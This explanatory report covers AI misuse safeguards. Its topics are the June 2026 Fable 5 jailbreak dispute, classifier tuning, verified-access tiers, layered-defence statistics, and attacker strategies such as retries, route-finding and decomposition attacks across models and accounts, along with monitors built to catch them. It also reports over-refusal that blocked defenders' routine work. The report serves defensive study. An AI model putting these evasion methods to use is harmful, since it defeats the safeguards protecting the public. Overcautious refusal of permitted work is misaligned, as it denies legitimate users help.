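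Vulnerability finding needs its own rule because attackers and defenders both depend on it. In Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, where other widely available models cannot match the result. It reasons that learning about a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can repair it. That advantage disappears if only one model can find the flaw and an attacker is using it. Anthropic also blocks the automatic writing of exploits, because an attacker can build one from a published flaw or a patch.

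This policy is based on the case in which H is zero, but it is hard to apply to individual requests. Two users may submit different programs with the same words, one containing an elementary mistake and the other a flaw only a top expert would find. The classifier has to act before anyone knows which kind of flaw a program contains. Anthropic must also keep testing what other models can do, because the line moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. If every developer allows whatever its competitors allow, one permissive company can set the standard for all of them.

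### The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a report on a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but supplied patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several manual steps.

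Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explains that it could still worry an official because the model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the repair to locate the flaw. The incident therefore involved a step that is useful to both defenders and attackers.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or Friday morning. In its public statement, Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. The statement did not discuss the findings.

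Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. That evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

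Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws. It later tested other models on the cases in the report and said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also disclosed something it had left out of the first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

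Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and outside support for them is limited. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also denied that Fable 5 had unique abilities of this kind. The signatories knew the other models from their work, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. Her reading of it supports Anthropic's description of the method but does not independently confirm the comparison between models.

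Officials judged the danger by what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reports the argument that foreign adversaries could get past the safeguards if American researchers could.

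Anthropic has the better argument about the results in the report. If weaker models find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 from finding them protects nobody. But known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether the same technique would reveal a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Settling that would require trying the technique on much harder code and comparing the results with those of other models. The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because, even if it added little to what attackers could already do, Anthropic classes writing exploits as a task that Fable 5 should block.

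Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, criticized the process, telling CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified but should come from a transparent process with consistent standards. A developer can't set a stable line without knowing whether the government will judge it by the harm a jailbreak enables or by whether any jailbreak exists.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The 99 per cent figure therefore measures performance on a known attack and gives little information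 about new ones.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a more limited statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

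### Defenders' complaints

Defenders had complained about Fable 5 before the new classifier made it stricter. The open letter said the original protections were so aggressive that they became a joke among security workers on launch day. CyberScoop reports that some of these workers could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that Anthropic now more often flagged requests for routine coding and debugging, which defenders do all day. She argued that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because few of them would qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, could use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls do not reach. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

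Her argument is convincing for any task that those other models do equally well, and Anthropic's uplift rule follows the same principle. It is weaker for tasks on which Mythos 5 is well ahead, since an attacker who switches to a weaker model gets less help. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to catch up within months. If she is right, blocking those tasks gives defenders a few months to repair flaws, and the value of the block depends on whether their tools are good enough to make use of that time.

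Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not just Anthropic's. None of these accounts measures how much work defenders lost, or how often the fallback model's answer was good enough. Anthropic later set a less restrictive line for a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 passes suspicious cyber requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

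### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and later relaxed the block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the company chose the broad block deliberately, because its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift and the worst outcome could be catastrophic. In the threshold formula, H was so large that even a very small p justified a block.

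The subject also makes harmful intent hard to recognise, because legitimate work can involve pathogens and toxins. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. But the early classifier also caught requests with no plausible connection to weapons, and Moussouris mocked it for reacting to a question about flatulence in bees.

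Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It released the model with a broad classifier and spent the following weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. After consulting experts, it used these rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent across its products.

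The improvement should mostly benefit health professionals and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

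The 85 per cent figure covers false positives but not the harmful requests that the classifier misses. A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, which doesn't necessarily do so. Anthropic describes the second approach and says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But it didn't publish the rate of missed requests before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model less safe.

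### Verified access

Anthropic blocked high-risk dual use in Fable 5 because it could not yet restrict the work to known users. It addresses this problem on other models by giving verified users fewer blocks. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, sets out three tiers that cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
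|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Adds authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

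The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Red teams must also provide evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports, and confirm that they run background checks. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

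An attacker can still gain access by passing the verification check or by taking over a verified user's account. To guard against account theft, Anthropic requires organisations to attest to measures such as multi-factor authentication and frequent replacement of access keys. It also retains data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. An independent tester without a company cannot apply for Red Team Access, however skilled, and a security firm needs separate approval before using the programme for clients.

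Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each challenge five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68 per cent). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives almost the same rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model without safeguards.

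The Defense Access result supports the idea of choosing which steps to block. Anthropic allowed these users several kinds of defensive work, yet 46 of 50 attempts at a complete operation were still blocked at some step. But a blocked attempt may have produced useful results first, and an attacker could complete the blocked step another way. The test also used only ten challenges, which is a small sample. At the Red Team tier, the classifiers added no protection on this test, so safety there depends on verification, monitoring and the remaining prohibitions.

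Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders lose when they are blocked. The project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic calls this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own programme, and partners sorted their findings in different ways. The figures do not show how many of the flaws a freely available model would have found.

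OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In February 2026, it introduced identity checks for people doing cybersecurity work. It later added access tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less of that work. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of its Daybreak programme for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and finding flaws. Daybreak Red adds offensive tasks and offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work. Anthropic, by contrast, mainly adjusts the safeguards around its general models.

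Axios says that Blue tier members can use the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says that they use it with system-level safeguards. Which report is correct affects how much protection depends on the identity check.

OpenAI set a stricter line for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company restricted Astra's advanced cyber features because of concerns about hacking. When Astra launched in September, it would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned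 to open more complex work to trusted Daybreak users later. Until then, approved defenders who needed help with exploits could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

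## Deciding how many safeguards to stack on one step

The safeguard at a step will miss some harmful requests wherever the developer sets the line. The developer can spend the rest of its budget on a second safeguard for that step or on a first one for a step it has left open. Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for using several protections so that some still hold when others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which need reliable normal operation as well as surveillance and emergency plans. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that security advice routinely recommends more layers without putting a value on any of them. The value of a second safeguard depends on how many of the harmful requests missed by the first it catches.

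### When both layers miss

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of harmful requests that two layers miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one layer gives no information about the other. If a request gets through only when both layers miss it, then

joint miss rate = p1p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

With both miss rates at 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09, so

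r = 0 gives 0.01; r = 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055; r = 1 gives 0.10.

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, together they miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent and 5.5 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second layer catches only 45 per cent of the harmful requests that get past the first.

The correlation between two layers' misses can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10 per cent and the other 2 per cent, the highest possible correlation is 0.43. At that correlation, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. A developer can avoid misreading the correlation by running the second layer on the requests that got past the first and counting how many it stops.

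Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attacker has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each with the AI system's help. Without help, he has no chance of succeeding at the first step and a 0.4 chance at the second. The developer has one safeguard on the first step and has the resources to add one more. Each safeguard has a miss rate of 10 per cent.

| Where the second safeguard goes | Attacker's chance of completing both steps |
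|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.064 |
| First step, r = 0 | 0.006 |
| First step, r = 0.5 | 0.035 |
| First step, r = 0.8 | 0.052 |
| Second step | 0.035 |

The developer should put both safeguards on the first step if their correlation is below 0.5, and cover the second step if it is higher. This threshold depends on uplift, which is how much the system helps the attacker with the second step. A safeguard on the second step would achieve nothing if the attacker could complete that step just as well without the system. If he had no chance of completing it without help, the safeguard would be as effective there as a fully independent extra layer on the first step.

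The figure for covering the second step assumes that the safeguards on the two steps fail independently. If the developer uses the same classifier for both, a universal jailbreak may defeat both. Adding more safeguards to the first step also doesn't stop an attacker whose route avoids that step.

### The cost in false positives

When either layer can block a request, a second layer can also add false positives. If each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate requests, together they block at most 2 per cent, or 1.99 per cent if their errors are independent and 1 per cent if they block exactly the same requests. Instead of adding a second classifier, the developer could make the first one stricter, which would also increase false positives. A fair comparison is therefore between the numbers of harmful requests the two options miss at the same false positive rate.

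Requiring both layers to agree before blocking reduces false positives, to 0.01 per cent in this example if errors are independent. But it also increases misses, so two independent layers that each miss 10 per cent miss 19 per cent together. Developers can limit this problem with a cascade, in which a very sensitive first layer passes suspicious requests to a second layer instead of refusing them.

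*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger text classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier published version. It used about one fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier run on every exchange.

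Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar design on cyber misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and passes the cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, with the language model handling about 8 per cent of cases, though the error bars were wide.

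A cascade gives less depth than two layers that both check everything, because a harmful request that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the second layer. Its main benefits are lower costs and fewer refusals, which leave the developer room to add safeguards on another step.

### A test of seven layers

Security researchers often assume that different kinds of safeguards make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this assumption on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. They combined seven safeguards:

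- a guard model, which is a text classifier that checks both prompts and answers;
- two probes that read different layers of the model;
- a filter for text that the model finds improbable;
- a statistical check for unusual text;
- an added instruction that encourages refusal;
- a voting method that compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt.

The main attacker knew which defence it faced. It ran a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines prompts and keeps the best, on 100 harmful requests in three independent runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated three quantities: how often the same requests succeed against two safeguards with separate prompts written for each, how often two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often attacks beat the assembled stack. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only when both safeguards face the same prompt, so a correlation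 measured from separate attacks cannot be used in it directly.

In the separate attacks, the correlations between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against the model without safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, almost as high as the highest of these. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this difference in difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that shared blind spots in their designs were the reason.

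Two safeguards tested on the same 800 attack prompts had perfectly correlated results because neither blocked any of them. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. A developer should therefore check whether each safeguard blocks real attacks before studying how its errors overlap with those of the others.

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
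|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Voting method alone | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model was not worthwhile. It more than tripled refusals of harmless requests, and the difference in attacks let through, between 3 and 2 per cent, was too small for the test to resolve. Adding the guard model to the other six clearly helped. Without it, the six together let through 57 per cent of attacks, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger member. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which has stronger safety training, the six-layer stack let through 6.3 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for its best member.

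Testing the layers separately also made the stack look better than it was. An attack on six stacked safeguards would have succeeded 47 per cent of the time if it had worked only on requests that beat each safeguard separately, but it succeeded 57 per cent of the time. Based on the separate tests, all seven safeguards together should have refused 60 per cent of harmless requests, but they refused 83 per cent. Adding up false positives assumes that each layer only accepts or rejects a request. Two of these safeguards change the prompt or the instructions, and of the 100 harmless requests, the stack refused 23 that no single layer had refused.

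Which layers looked strong depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attacks with a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading the replies. It got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the genetic search, and made about one thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had kept only the guard model because of the first test would have overestimated its protection.

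These results come from two small, old models and single-message attacks. Most of the safeguards also barely worked against the main attacker, so the results are more informative about stacking weak layers than about commercial systems. Strong layers are harder to study because they fail too rarely to give a reliable correlation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately, to locate a weak component, and together, to find weaknesses that appear only when working components interact. Only the combined test gives a miss rate that a developer can use to compare adding another layer to the same step with adding a safeguard to a different step.

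### Keeping the layers separate

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that attacks designed for layered pipelines can defeat combinations of safeguards that stop ordinary attacks. They advise developers not to reveal which layer blocked a request, and to make refusals from a classifier and the main model look similar. They also recommend restricting access to the safeguard models and closely related models, because attackers can practise on them. They suggest making the safeguard models meaningfully different from models available to attackers, for example by training them on private data.

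Hiding which safeguard refused a request can leave honest users unsure whether to reword it or apply for verified access. Keeping training data private also does not by itself make a developer's safeguards independent of each other, because two classifiers trained on the same private examples may both miss the same kind of harmful request.

### Which layers are likely to fail differently

A text classifier checks the wording of a request, an identity check verifies who is asking, and a later review of accounts can look for patterns across many conversations. Someone who disguises a request well enough to fool the classifier still has to pass the identity check, and a thief using a stolen verified account has to get the request past the classifier. The later review may catch either of them.

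These differences help only if the developer lets each layer work independently. If passing an identity check switches off the classifier, as it largely did for Red Team Access in Anthropic's test, the check replaces the classifier instead of adding a layer. Human review can also depend on a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes a Microsoft service in which employees assess content that automated classifiers have flagged. If reviewers see only flagged content, they can correct false positives but cannot find what the classifier missed. Searching logs that include unflagged conversations can reveal these misses, but it intrudes more on privacy.

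Layers that work quite differently can also fail together because attackers differ in skill. Someone with money and experience may be better at obtaining a false identity, disguising requests and spreading them over accounts. Even if the layers fail independently for attackers of equal skill, their failures will tend to be correlated across all attackers.

Two language models trained on similar data are more likely to miss the same attacks, though most of the measurements come from other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or share characteristics. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The correlation may be different for missed attacks,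 but if it were also 0.77 for two classifiers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, 7.9 per cent of attacks would get past both. A second classifier from another company may therefore help less than a developer expects.

How the models' answers are combined also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. A stack of safeguards in which any layer can block would act on a correct warning from a single layer, but it would also act on every false alarm.

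Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of safeguards directly, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. They set each combination to refuse 0.1 per cent of a sample of ordinary conversations. Adding a probe to a text classifier reduced successful attacks considerably more than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's, although both had learned from the same kind of training data. Reading the model's internal activations apparently gave the probe information that the text classifier did not use.

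That comparison used a fixed set of jailbreaks, and adaptive attackers can remove the advantage. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one probe blocked 89 per cent of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts from the genetic search. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their full system against human attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system without a probe. At that rate, they would have found about four in the newer test, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging but does not show how much the probe added, particularly since the new system also differed in other ways.

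None of these experiments measured how often a text classifier, an identity check and a later account review miss the same attacker. Combining these three may be the most useful option a developer has, but the argument for it is based on how they work, and the developer has no measured correlation to put into the formula.

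## Testing the choice against attackers who retry, change route or split the task

Miss rates are usually measured on a single attempt by an attacker who does not adapt. A developer that uses these rates to choose which steps to block still has to test what happens when attackers retry, go around the blocks, or split a task into requests that look harmless.

### Retrying

If a safeguard stops 90 per cent of attempts, and earlier attempts do not affect later ones, the chance of getting through at least once in ten tries is

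1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

If a safeguard stops 90 per cent of single attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To hold that chance to 10 per cent over ten tries, the safeguard would have to stop about 99 per cent of single attempts.

Retries also weaken the protection from blocking several steps. Suppose that each of four steps has a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts, and that the attacker can get no help elsewhere. With one try at each step, he has one chance in 10,000 of completing the attack. With ten tries per step, his chance of getting past each step rises to 0.65, and his chance of completing the attack is 0.65⁴ = 0.18. With 50 tries per step, his chance of completing it is 0.98.

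Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who resends the same prompt may fail every time, while one who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

A ban limits the number of tries. If the developer bans an account at its third blocked request, the attacker gets three tries per account, and his chance of getting through with one account is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. Banning at the first block would cut this to 0.10, but it would also ban more honest users. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63 per cent chance of being banned, compared with 8 per cent if the ban came at the third block.

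The attacker can also open new accounts. At three tries per account, five accounts give him 15 tries and a 0.79 chance of succeeding at least once. He needs 3.7 accounts on average, so a fee of $20 per account would cost him about $74, while honest customers would pay it only once. That might put off a petty fraudster but not a ransomware gang.

Attackers who switch accounts face obstacles besides the expense. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that each new account may need a new payment or verification method, and that banks' identity checks may limit how many of these methods one person can get. Frequent switching may also create patterns that the developer can detect. The paper does not measure how much any of this deters attackers.

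### Changing route

In most of the allocation models described earlier, the attacker either knows which steps are blocked or guesses. *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which the attacker has to find the blocks by trial and error.

The simulated attacker moves through a graph of 1,110 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Each of the graph's 6,653 links is a move from one technique to another that real attackers have made, taken from reports on 170 groups and 50 campaigns. The attacker starts from one of 12 ways into a company and tries to reach the last step of a ransomware attack, encrypting the company's data. The defender blocks a fixed set of techniques, and a blocked technique never works.

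An optimisation program chose the blocks and found that 25 are enough to cut every route in the graph. When limited to 5, 10, 15 or 20 blocks, it searched for the sets that separated the most entry points from the goal and lengthened the remaining routes.

Shin and colleagues compared two attackers. One picks each move at random, favouring those most common in the records, and keeps no memory between attacks. The other uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for every move and adjusts it after each outcome. This attacker gains 1,000 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for hitting a block and loses 0.1 for every move. Both attackers can try a blocked move up to ten times and can go back a step to look for another route.

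In 1,000 attacks at each budget, the learning attacker succeeded more often than the other attacker at every budget below 25. With all 25 blocks in place, neither ever succeeded. The learning attacker's success rate generally rose as it gained experience, and its routes became shorter. It was not fully trained when the run ended, because Shin and colleagues' schedule still had it choosing more than a third of its moves at random. A longer run would probably have widened the gap between the two attackers.

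The best 20 techniques to block and the best 25 have only three in common. A defender who started by blocking the 20 would need 22 more blocks, rather than five, to complete the cut. A developer who expects its budget to grow should work out the complete cut early and build towards it, even if this gives slightly less protection in the meantime.

The simulation resembles an AI service in that attackers can see what the defender blocks and share what they learn. But the learning attacker made 1,000 complete attacks against defences that never changed, and it never lost an account. A real service can ban users and retrain its classifiers. Shin and colleagues plan to study how often a defender should replace its blocks to make the attacker's experience useless.

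In other respects, the simulation is easier for the defender than an AI service would be. Its blocks never fail, whereas a safeguard on an AI system misses some requests, so even a complete cut would leave the attacker some chance. The cut is also complete only for transitions that attackers have already made. Security firms have documented those transitions for years, but there are far fewer records of AI misuse to map. The main lesson that carries over is that an optimal but incomplete set of blocks loses much of its value once attackers have time to explore.

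### Switching to another model

An attacker who is refused can also take the request to another company's model, or run an open-weight model himself, where he faces no bans and can train away the refusals. A block on one service therefore denies him only the help he cannot get from the best available substitute.

That amount depends on how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. In 2025, Brown and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were at least six months behind the best proprietary ones, and noted that the gap was closing. That estimate is now two years old, too old to justify a block. A general figure is also a poor guide to any single step, because an open-weight model may lag well behind on average and still do one task equally well. The developer has to test the substitutes on the step it means to block.

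Brown and colleagues also describe cases in which a block is still useful even though the attacker has a substitute of equal ability. A company's service may run the same model a hundred times faster than the attacker's own computer, or connect it to tools and private data that he lacks. Blocking him from the service then slows him down, even if he has an identical copy of the weights.

### Splitting the task

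An attacker can use a guarded model and an unguarded one together. In a decomposition attack, he splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combines the answers elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this works well when he divides the parts between models. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. A capable, well-guarded model will do the difficult part, and a weak model that rarely refuses can do the easy one.

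One test used 300 requests for program code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the guarded model, wrote sound code from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, then added it. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. GPT-4 graded the results and another language model had written the tasks, but grading errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

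The guarded model helped some partners much more than others. Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate by 39 percentage points for Llama 2 70B, 25 for Mistral 7B and only 6 for Mixtral 8x7B. A developer therefore cannot measure how much its model helps an attacker by testing that model alone. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new model from another company may be a dangerous partner.

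These models are now old, and some weak models could do the tasks. Brown and colleagues built a harder test in 2025. They generated thousands of biology questions and kept 50 that weak models answered wrongly, that well-guarded models refused, and that strong models without such guards could answer. To answer these questions, the attacker needs help that he cannot get from his own model. He uses a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split each question and assemble the answers, and may call the guarded model up to 12 times.

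| Guarded model | Direct question | Best jailbreak tested | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly. Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question but answered nearly half of the parts. Jailbreaks worked better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. Splitting may therefore become the more attractive method as developers make refusals more reliable. However, the questions are multiple choice, so some correct answers are lucky guesses, and answering a question is far from completing a step in the real world. In a similar test on cybersecurity, splitting helped less, partly because the models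 refused fewer of the direct questions.

Attackers already use this method. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had about thirty targets worldwide. They used separate software to divide the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and gave these to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, then banned the accounts it had identified.

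### Monitoring across conversations

A safeguard that reads one request at a time is unlikely to catch a split task, because no single request contains anything wrong. The 2025 benchmark measures this with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After further training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

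Brown and colleagues then used the detector to classify users instead of single requests. A simple version reads each user's latest requests, but an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to displace the suspicious ones. Their improved version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and gives them to a language model to read together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier, so the benefit depends on how well the model can detect what the requests have in common.

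Even with the improved version, false positives increased considerably for every classifier as the attacker added more harmless requests. The method also assumes that the developer can trace all of a user's requests to one account.

Brown and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. They first built an attack in which a supervising model receives a hacking exercise, divides it into what look like ordinary engineering jobs, and gives each to a separate agent under a different account. The supervisor, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40 per cent with the help of GPT-5.2 agents that were not told the goal. A monitor that checked each conversation separately caught this attack only about a fifth of the time, although it caught nearly every task split within a single conversation.

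Their remedy is a monitor that works across accounts in four stages:

- an ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score;
- the system places the request in a cluster with similar requests from other users;
- once enough suspicion has built up in a cluster, a language model reads its most suspicious entries together;
- if they appear to belong to one attack, the system refuses the request.

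Only about 1 per cent of requests take noticeably longer as a result, because the language model reads so few clusters.

When there were ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks, with false positives in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar false positive rate. When there were a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 per cent and the ordinary monitor 55 per cent, with false positives in about 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations.

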